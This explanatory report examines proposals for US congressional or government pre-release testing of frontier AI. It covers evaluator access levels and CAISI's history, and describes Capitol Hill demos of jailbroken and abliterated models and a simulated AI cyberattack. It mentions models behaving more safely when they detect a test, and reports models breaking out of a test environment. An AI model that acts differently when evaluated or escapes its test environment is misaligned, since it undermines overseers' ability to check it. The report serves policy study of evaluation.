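# Proposals for Congress to Test AI Systems Before Release

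## Who tests AI models before release, and where Congress fits in

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before its developer releases it outside the company. Developers test their own models. Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit research organisation, also test some of them by arrangement, as does the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small centre in the US Department of Commerce. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

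Some members of the US Congress want to examine powerful AI models themselves, or have the government do so, before the models are released to the public. The process would depend on when testing starts, what the developer provides and which part of the government does the testing.

### From training to release

A frontier model takes months to train. The developer first adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, using enormous amounts of text, and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders can test the model even during training. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer could share with them, including "checkpoints" (copies saved at various points in training) and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous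 requests.

Once the model works, the company's staff may begin to use it, for instance to write software or run experiments. This is called internal deployment, and it can start before anyone outside the company has access. Government testers sometimes see models this early. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

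The developer may next give the model to selected customers. According to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offered its cybersecurity model Mythos 5 only to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing and released a less powerful related model, Fable 5, to the public. Giving partners limited access already counts as deployment. A test that begins after the partners have the model is too late to protect them or anyone they affect, even if it comes before general release.

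If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off after release. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when the government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and the company blocked everyone in order to comply. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot remove those copies from other people's machines. A test that might stop the release of an open-weight model therefore has to take place before the weights go online.

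Developers keep changing a model until they release it. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who tests early may therefore receive a version that differs too much from the one customers eventually use.

### What a tester can see

Some tests measure whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Others examine how the model behaves when left to carry out a task, or whether its safeguards hold under attack. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the system fail or do harm.

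FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that in October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the Commerce Department centre. The questions concern procedures that could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that the best answered accurately about 67% of the time. The models usually answered even the questions they classed as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions from the models before testing, because a model trained on a test can score well without the underlying skill.

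Testers need only a model to run a set of questions. Other tests require much more, and Charnock and colleagues sort what a developer may provide into levels.

| Access to the model | What the tester receives | What the tester can find out |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | The public product, with its filters and usage limits | How the product behaves for ordinary customers, once they already have it |
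| Black-box | The ability to put questions to the model before release; sometimes its written reasoning, or a version without safeguards | Many dangerous abilities, and some of the prompts that defeat the safeguards |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, and the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data | More exact estimates of ability, and behaviour that ordinary questions do not bring out |
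| White-box | A full view of the model's internal computation, with the means to alter it | Hidden abilities and behaviour that questioning can miss entirely |

A company demonstration is weaker evidence than any of these. Company staff choose and run the task, so the audience learns that the model can do that task but very little about what else it can do.

Removing a model's safeguards helps testers find out what it can do. If the finished product declines to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be trained to refuse. A "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around the refusal, creates a danger only in the second case. Testers can tell the two cases apart by using a version without safeguards. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so the government's testers can learn much more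 about what a model can do than a member of Congress with an ordinary subscription.

Black-box testing can still miss rare dangerous answers. If a model gives such an answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, though millions of users would soon encounter it. A tester with grey-box access can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and use those probabilities to calculate how likely a given answer is without waiting for it to appear.

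Another problem is "evaluation awareness". Some models can distinguish a test from real use and may behave more safely in the test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need to see inside the model. Apollo conducts such evaluations and has an interest in the answer, but the problem is real. If a model's outputs change during a test, asking more questions of the same sort may only produce more reassuring outputs.

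Developers have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access to their models. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* attributes the impasse to trade secrets, and proposes special hardware that would let an evaluator analyse a model's workings without obtaining its weights. A helpful-only model could also cause harm if misused. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks, for example by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site, but concede that some of the technical tools are still too cumbersome for routine use.

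Some questions don't require the deepest access to a system. NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, notes in *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* that a system's inputs and outputs may be enough to check whether it discriminates unlawfully.

Outside testers also need documents and time. A developer can share its internal test reports in full or only confirm that they agree with the outside tester's findings; METR once received such a confirmation from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week. A clean result after a week is weak evidence of safety. Charnock and colleagues argue that in so short a period testers can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time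 to design new tests or repeat those that failed.

### The division of labour in Washington

Congress makes federal law, and the president and the agencies carry it out. An agency can hire engineers, sign agreements with companies, handle classified material and run tests week after week. Congress sets the agencies' duties in law, decides their funding, and questions officials and company executives at hearings. It gets advice from its committee staff and from support bodies such as the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor. It closed another support body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

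The executive branch set up CAISI, and Congress has not formally authorised it, FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June 2026. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The draft bill that FedScoop describes, from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would write the centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for three years. Until such a bill passes, an administration can rename the centre or change its tasks without asking Congress, as administrations have readily done in the centre's short history.

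### How federal testing arose

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that introduced reporting duties for the largest AI projects. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) groups the requirements emerging at the time into four kinds: companies were to notify the government of frontier training runs, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of their safety tests.

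The order applied these duties to models above a compute threshold, which it set at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations used in training. Belfield explains that a government would rather regulate models by what they can do, but often nobody knows that until training is over, whereas a company can estimate the computing power in advance. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and it loses its value as a measure if better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

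The order required the companies to share their own test results, but not to get government approval before release. Belfield treated such approval as a possible later step, a "release gate" at which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether a risky model could be released.

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, its first with developers. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, which ended its reporting duties. The institute remained, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing.

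The agreements also survived, but the centre renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced a parallel agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute. In late June, Meta was the only major American developer without a CAISI agreement, and a spokesperson told reporters that the company hoped to sign one soon. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, mentions voluntary agreements but does not list the companies, so the public record of who takes part consists mostly of announcements. An executive order of June 2, 2026 added a voluntary scheme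 for early government access.

The agreements cover testing before and after release, and they allow experts from across the government to work in classified settings. Their stated purposes include "voluntary product improvements", and NIST mentions no power to delay a release. The centre concentrates on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that this focus leaves out other public concerns, such as privacy, and that a body which depends on developers' consent is not independent of them. She allows that the centre's tests may be rigorous, but a developer can decline to take part.

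On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order governs official communications and documents other than statutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Bills drafted earlier in the year, including the Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), use versions of the older name.

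By November the centre had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with the centre's findings, while others thought the connection might bring it more money. The same story, carried by ABC News, said the centre had stopped publishing its research, but its guidance on how to test is still coming out. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. Congress began asking in August about a different kind of publication, the reports on how safely particular systems had performed.

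### Three meanings of testing by Congress

Calls for Congress to "test" AI can refer to different arrangements, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Congress could test models itself, with members, their staff or a support body giving a model tasks and judging the results. They would gain first-hand knowledge, but only as much as their access allowed. A staff member using the public product can learn only what any customer can, and only after release. Deeper testing would require technical staff, secure facilities and either the developer's consent or a law compelling access. Finding a danger would not by itself give Congress a way to stop the release.

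Congress could instead receive results from others. A company might demonstrate its model to a committee, or an agency might send a report. This requires much less expertise, but legislators see only what the tester chooses or is required to share. The unanswered questions of August 2026 arose in this situation, when an agency had done the testing and Congress could not read the reports.

Congress could instead order an agency to test models. The law could fund the agency but let developers choose whether to take part, or it could require them to hand over their models. It could go further and introduce licensing, under which a developer may not release a model until the government approves it. In each case, legislators would not have to test models themselves, and they might never see the results unless the law also required the agency to report to them.

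## The argument that waiting for harm leaves no time to correct it

The case for testing AI models before release is mostly an argument about time. Governments often regulate a product only after it has hurt people. Supporters of testing fear that the first serious harm from a very capable AI model could be too large or too fast for that approach to work. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI could cause some harms that nobody can reverse, and others that spread faster than public institutions respond.
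2. Congress takes years to pass a major law.
3. A developer will struggle to withdraw a model once people depend on it, and cannot withdraw an open-weight model at all.
4. On average, a test costs less than the harm it prevents.
5. Someone should therefore test each powerful model before its release.

The conclusion also assumes that tests will find at least some of the dangerous models and that someone will be able to act on the results. Supporters often leave these assumptions unstated. Hatheway argues that a government review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

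### Harms, laws and recalls

When a chemical plant explodes, its neighbours can claim on the owner's insurance or sue. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, points out that such remedies assume money can make up for the harm. No fund could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe, so the article calls for licensing and independent testing in advance.

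Experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, because the evidence on risks such as biological weapons is inconclusive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The companies had not shown that the models would help, and it is still hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials would hinder a novice.

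It is easier to show that Congress is slow. Bengio and colleagues contrast models that improve from month to month with major laws that take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. In mid-September 2026, after a week of public warnings from AI researchers and executives, the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign, and none of its AI bills was close to becoming law, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Correcting an old law can take longer still. Congress shielded online platforms from most liability for users' posts in 1996, and Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) note in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* that a strong reaction against the harms of social media has come only thirty years later.

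Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same complaint in June 2026. According to *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026), he wrote that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the years Congress can take to act. Amodei wants mandatory tests for frontier models, like those for airplanes, and a government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Such a law would take as long to pass as any other, but once in force it would cover every later model without a new vote.

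The executive branch can sometimes respond to a danger within days, much faster than Congress, at least when the model runs on an American company's servers. It placed an export control on Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after release, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall or fix every copy. Bengio and colleagues explain that even if hosting sites delete their copies, the developer cannot force anyone to install a safer version, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that testers look for the worst possible misuse before release, including by deliberately retraining the model to do harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing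 models openly if they pass concrete safety tests and delaying those that do not.

### Two dilemmas about acting early

The best-known version of the timing problem comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in which the British scholar David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". A new technology is easy to change while few people use it, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and control has become slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

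*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that knowledge of a technology's effects is missing early on because the technology is still changing and many of its effects appear only when companies build products with it and large numbers of people use them.

Supporters of testing can cite Collingridge because they want to learn about a model while its developer can still change it easily. Opponents can reply that he thought early knowledge was what was lacking, and that a few weeks of tests will not supply it. His own advice differed from both positions. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he wanted societies to choose technologies they could correct later, keep several options open and avoid depending on a few very large systems. By that reasoning, a model on a company's servers is preferable to one that anyone can download, whatever the tests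 find.

The *International AI Safety Report* calls a related problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that are ineffective or harmful, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report, which Bengio chairs with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes this choice but does not recommend a policy.

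Testing can ease the evidence dilemma because it produces information before anyone has to choose a permanent rule. Part of the dilemma remains, since a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how it will behave after release.

### Lessons from other industries

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of academics how the state should approach frontier AI. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), argues that good policy can rest on predictions as well as on harm that has already happened. It says nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage, and then looks at how governments handled earlier technologies.

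Bommasani and colleagues use an example from the early internet. In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program to count the machines on the network. The program spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had warned about weak computer security long before, but the network's designers had built it for a small, trusted community, and many of the weaknesses remained when it became a commercial system. The case supports early attention to safety, but it does not show what the downsides of stricter rules would have been. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the same early design made the internet's enormous benefits possible.

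Tobacco is a weaker precedent for testing before release. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, yet the first warning on American cigarette packets came in 1966, and the companies did not reach their main settlement with the states until 1998. A test lasting a few weeks would almost certainly have missed a disease that takes decades to develop. The companies' campaign to cast doubt on the research, which included hiding their own findings, is a better argument for disclosure and independent checks than for testing before release.

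Climate change is a closer parallel to AI because scientists predicted the damage before most of it occurred. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming fairly accurately while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues also cite the Stern Review, a study for the British government, which put the cost of inaction at 5% to perhaps 20% of global output a year, and the cost of cutting emissions at about 1%. Nobody has comparably solid figures for a dangerous AI model.

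Seat belts show that a safety rule can be cheap and leave a product just as useful. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. Regulators could count road deaths during those nine years and learn from them. Bommasani and colleagues think AI is moving too fast for such a long debate. They add that people can protect themselves in a car by buckling a belt, but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. They take no position on any particular bill, and most of their recommendations concern transparency, outside assessment and reporting harm after release.

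### A worked comparison of the costs

The premise about cost is easier to examine with numbers. The ones below are invented.

Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would do $50 billion of harm if nobody intervened. The expected harm is 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion. If the government waits and can still avert 90% of the harm after the first signs of trouble, the expected harm falls to $100 million. If it can avert only 10%, the expected harm is $900 million.

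Now suppose that the government tests the model first. The test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Each test delays a release, which costs $0.2 billion, and each model held back costs another $0.5 billion in lost benefits. The chance of holding a model back is 70% of 2% plus 10% of 98%, or 11.2%, so the expected cost of holding models back is about $0.06 billion per test. The test misses the other 30% of dangerous models, and the government can respond to those only after release, as it would without a test.

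| Expected cost, in billions of dollars | If 90% of the harm can still be averted | If 10% can still be averted |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for testing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Models held back | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Harm from dangerous models the test misses | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| **Total with testing** | **0.29** | **0.53** |
| **Total with waiting** | **0.10** | **0.90** |

Waiting costs less than testing only if the government can avert more than about 63% of the harm after release. Let *c* be the share it can avert. Waiting costs 1 − *c*, and testing costs 0.256 + 0.3(1 − *c*). The two are equal when 0.7(1 − *c*) = 0.256, so *c* is about 0.63.

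With these numbers, people who agree about everything else could still disagree about testing because they disagree about how correctable the harm would be. The government can avert more of the harm when a model runs on the developer's own servers, and less when the weights are public or the harm is complete within hours.

Other assumptions matter too. If the test catches only 35% of dangerous models, it is worth its cost only when the government could avert less than about 28% of the harm afterwards. If the chance of danger is 0.5% instead of 2%, the test never pays for itself at $50 billion of harm. At $500 billion, it pays for itself unless the government could avert more than about 86% of the harm. Much of the argument about rare catastrophes therefore depends on how likely they are and how much harm they would cause, and nobody can measure either well.

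Even in the original example, seven of every eight models held back are safe, which is a reason to respond to a bad result with further work before considering a ban. Belfield suggests that regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The example also assumes that a dangerous model does no harm once the test has caught it. That would be false if the company ignored the result, or if the model did damage before release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

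### What a delay costs

The most immediate objection is that a delay keeps useful tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House homeland security committee, says in the committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) that defenders need access to frontier models to protect their systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the export control of June 2026 barred cyber defenders in partner countries from using Anthropic's two newest models. The Commerce Department lifted the control within three weeks.

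A developer can reduce this drawback by giving defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with an early version of Mythos in April 2026, but at least some testing would still have to happen before defenders receive it.

The June restriction is also poor evidence of how burdensome planned testing would be, because the government imposed it without warning after release. Londono (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, complains that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. He opposes any system like drug approval, but he considers a formal process with published reasons and a right of appeal better than improvised restrictions, and he wants Congress to write the rules. According to Tom's Hardware, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, warns that unexplained restrictions will make companies slow to release new models.

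Planned reviews can also run long. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) gives the example of General Motors, which sought an exemption from federal safety standards for a self-driving car in January 2018. The agency reviewing the request took 15 months just to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew the request in 2020. In the worked example, a delay costing more than about $0.64 billion would make testing the worse choice even if none of the harm could be prevented later. A legal deadline would limit the delay but also what the testers could find.

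Competition with China makes any delay riskier. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that the United States would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate AI, according to The Straits Times. American tests would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing an equally dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

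This argument is good against long delays but weaker against short ones. A month-long review would use up only part of a lead of several months, and some of it could happen while the developer was still finishing the product. Holding back an American model prevents less harm if a foreign model with the same abilities is coming anyway, but it gives defenders time to fix weaknesses that both models could exploit. Competition also gives companies a reason to skip tests, since a company that delays can lose customers to a less careful rival. A rule covering every American developer would remove that disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones.

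### What only release can teach

In comments to the White House science office, ICLE makes the more fundamental objection that waiting has "option value", because a government that holds off can write better rules once it has seen what goes wrong, while a premature rule is hard to undo. Its model is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. Congress barred most safety rules for passengers until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, and required operators to tell passengers about the risks. ICLE credits this restraint with helping a thriving industry develop.

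Real use reveals problems that tests miss. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes that prevention cannot be enough and that the law needs better ways to compensate victims.

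However, the spaceflight law supports less waiting than ICLE suggests. Passengers had agreed to take the risk, but the Federal Aviation Administration kept its power to license launches in order to protect everyone else, so operators still needed permission before they flew. People harmed by someone else's use of an AI model are more like residents near the launch site than passengers.

The value of keeping options open can also favour testing, because waiting to regulate preserves the government's options only if it can still act later. Publishing a model's weights permanently removes one of the most important options. For models on a company's servers, gradual release is a reasonable compromise. The developer tests the model, gives it to a small group, and expands access as it learns more. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that one clearance is not enough, and that testers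 should retest a system whenever its tools, independence or surroundings change.

### Who gains from a testing requirement

Large companies can afford tests more easily than small ones. The newsletter Amuse on X describes a hypothetical market with only a few qualified assessors and waits of several months. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could survive the wait, but a laboratory with 12 engineers might run out of money. The companies may also shape the rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, study the risk of "regulatory capture", in which an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. Amodei's support for mandatory tests deserves some suspicion because his company would find them easier to pass than a new competitor would.

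In response, Belfield proposes testing only the largest models. Only a few companies can train them, once or twice a year, and he expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what they spend on development. This would exempt most small developers as long as very capable models remain expensive to train.

Government testers would reduce the dependence on a few private assessors, but Londono fears that an administration would use its approval power to punish companies it disliked. This is a particular concern when the product generates speech.

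### The record so far

Opponents can also point out that society has coped with most of the harm AI has done. ICLE notes that laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already apply to AI. Developers can repair faults and block abusive users. People have sued AI companies for defamation and wrongful death, and Schonander and MacCarthy report that one such case has ended in a settlement.

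The record is less reassuring than it seems, because a settlement paid to a family does not reverse a death. The record also comes partly from models that were tested. The companies that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 acted on test results they had obtained before release, and nobody knows what would have happened without those safeguards.

A good record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If every release carried the 2% risk in the worked example, the chance that none of 30 releases was a dangerous model would still be about 55%.

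## Lawmakers and staff trying AI models on Capitol Hill

Since January 2024, members of Congress and their staff have tried AI models, or watched others use them, at several sessions. Security researchers, an advocacy group, a developer and a federally funded university centre provided the demonstrations. Published accounts of the sessions where participants typed prompts themselves do not mention any unreleased frontier models, so those sessions were useful mainly for teaching the people who would have to write a testing law.

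### Breaking chatbots in 2024

In January 2024, about 100 lawmakers, congressional staff and others tried chatbots in a House office building, according to Axios' *Hackers bring AI security tests to Capitol Hill* (2024). Hackers on the Hill, a yearly event where security researchers meet congressional staff, hosted the session. The chatbots included Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had already released.

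Participants tried to push the models into giving specific, often malicious answers. Thousands of hackers had tried something similar at the DEF CON convention in 2023, but the organiser Sven Cattell told Axios that the Capitol Hill event was only meant to help people learn and was mostly conversation.

Staff were often surprised and worried by how easily they could get past the safeguards, according to Robust Intelligence's *AI Security Insights from Hackers on the Hill* (2024). Robust Intelligence, a security company that helped organise the event, describes the conversations as free from commercial agendas. Its representative nevertheless showed staff the company's product, a filter called AI Firewall. Staff entered attacks that had worked on a chatbot and watched the filter block them, which taught them how such a filter works but little about which attacks it would miss.

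A panel of six experts then discussed how people report flaws in AI models. They said reports travelled through informal channels such as Twitter threads, and they wanted something more systematic. The discussion may have been more useful to legislators than the hacking, because it identified a gap that a law could fill.

### An exhibition and a simulated cyberattack

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, held an exhibition in the Rayburn House Office Building on February 24, 2025. Research groups from 14 universities brought interactive demonstrations, according to the group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025). Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and congressional staff tried tools that designed new viruses, faked audio recordings and misrepresented drone deployments. The center's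 director, Jason Green-Lowe, said he was confident the exhibition would help motivate Congress to legislate.

The phrase "designed new viruses" is alarming, and the press release does not name the model or say whether a biologist checked the designs. In *U.S. Capitol — AI Congressional Demo Speaker*, Fonseca, one of the presenters, describes showing work on AI safety and explainability, the study of why a model produces a given answer. The programme was probably broader than the press release suggests.

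Members mostly watched demonstrations at a roundtable on July 22, 2025. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology, had invited Anthropic, Knightscope and Fiddler AI to show their technology. The event was to be livestreamed and open to the press, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chair Mace Announces Bipartisan Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

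The most detailed written account of Anthropic's simulated cyberattack demonstration is Citizen Portal's *Anthropic shows simulated Equifax-style cyberattack to illustrate AI dual‑use risks* (2025), an AI-generated summary that gets Mace's name wrong and so needs some caution. It reports that Kevin Troy, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, played a sped-up video of an attack on a replica of the network of Equifax, the credit bureau hacked in 2017. The attack took well under an hour and cost about ten cents in model access. Troy told members that Claude could not do this "out of the box" because it needed a special toolkit. He also urged testing before deployment and evaluation by outsiders.

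The video appears to come from a study by Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers had six language models attack ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each, with and without Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's plan of attack into exact computer commands. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four others. Without it, no model completed an attack on any network, and only one stole even a single file.

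The video showed a successful attack, but according to the study, that success depended on simulated networks that nobody was defending, known weaknesses, and some tools that the researchers had built with these scenarios in mind. Without these details, a member might have concluded that any Claude customer could steal from a credit bureau for ten cents. Troy tried to prevent that misunderstanding by telling members that the toolkit had taken substantial work and that the public could not easily use it.

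### Models that do not refuse

In 2026 the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) twice brought models without safeguards to Capitol Hill. NCITE is part of the University of Nebraska at Omaha, and the Department of Homeland Security supports it.

A model without safeguards keeps any dangerous knowledge it gained in training and no longer refuses to share it. NCITE calls a model "uncensored" if it is less likely to refuse and "abliterated" if someone has disabled its refusals altogether. The centre and the press also call these models "jailbroken", although they answer without a jailbreak prompt.

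People can download such models for free and run them on their own computers, where no company can see or block what they type. NCITE (2026) counts more than 5,000 abliterated models, up from none in 2023, though the count is weak evidence of how capable they are.

The House homeland security committee hosted the first session behind closed doors on April 22. NCITE researchers Sam Hunter and Joel Elson led it, and members and students typed in prompts about attacks, explosives and other violence (NCITE, 2026). The models came from American and foreign developers, but the organisers concealed their names, according to a Politico article reprinted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

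Politico says the session was for all House members, but NCITE later described the audience as the 33-member committee. The committee called the event bipartisan, but the only participating members Politico and NCITE name are Republicans. One of them, committee chairman Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and said it answered in under three seconds.

Members told reporters that the session had made regulating AI feel more urgent, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, said Congress was "light years behind". The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings on their new cybersecurity models. In May, Anthropic demonstrated one of these models, Mythos, to members.

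The committee invited NCITE back for an all-day exhibition on September 1, this time for all of Congress. Six researchers and eight students ran seven laptop stations on subjects ranging from radicalisation to propaganda. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, visited all seven. He had not known that abliterated models existed.

NCITE describes three congressional aides gathered round a laptop while one of them typed questions into an AI model about planning a terrorist attack, then asked whether to go ahead with it. The aides shook their heads in disbelief at the replies. One, who works for a member from Louisiana, called the experience "a real wake-up call".

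### Why a demonstration is not a test

A demonstration shows that something can happen. A tester has to set up a test whose result could differ depending on whether the model is dangerous, and then measure that result.

One advantage of the NCITE sessions over a company's video was that participants chose their own prompts, so the organisers could not limit them to ones that would produce striking answers. However, the organisers chose the models and hid their names. This avoided advertising the models, but it also prevented anyone else from repeating the exercise or finding out whether the models were new or years old.

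*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions for drawing conclusions about a model's safety from a test. The tester needs enough trials to separate a real difference from chance, inputs that resemble those the model will receive in use, and reason to think the results extend beyond the prompts tested. An afternoon of prompts improvised by visitors meets none of these conditions. Nobody described a scoring system at any of the hands-on sessions.

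A single harmful answer can still be good evidence. Kaur explains that if testers can reproduce it, it shows that the model can produce such an answer, however many harmless answers it also gives. It does not show how often the model would do so.

An abliterated model can be expected to answer almost every time, since its makers removed its refusals. The more important question is whether its answers would help an attacker. Kaur warns that a test procedure provides no evidence if it succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, and the same problem arises here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model whose advice works gives a convincing answer 95% of the time, and a model whose advice is useless does so 90% of the time. Someone who initially thinks the two are equally likely should, after seeing one convincing answer, raise the probability that the advice works from 50% to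 only about 51%.

An expert could do much better. If specialists would approve 80% of the first model's answers and 10% of the second's, a single approval should raise the probability to about 89%. None of the accounts of the NCITE sessions describes such a check.

In its own research, NCITE gave the same request for an attack plan to an ordinary model and an abliterated one. The ordinary model refused and the abliterated one complied, which confirms that its safeguards were missing. It would be more informative to compare the abliterated model's answer with what a person could find using a search engine or an older model. Without that comparison, a member of Congress cannot tell how much of the danger is new.

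These sessions can also give people false reassurance. A staff member who fails to break a chatbot in ten minutes has learned very little about its safety. Kaur calculates that if one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a tester would need about 458 prompts without a harmful answer to raise the odds tenfold that they are using the safer model. Bengio and colleagues point out that even professional red teams' results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds of attack they make.

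Whatever the participants found, they could not have stopped a release. Llama 2 and the abliterated models were already in circulation.

### When Senate staff tested Instagram

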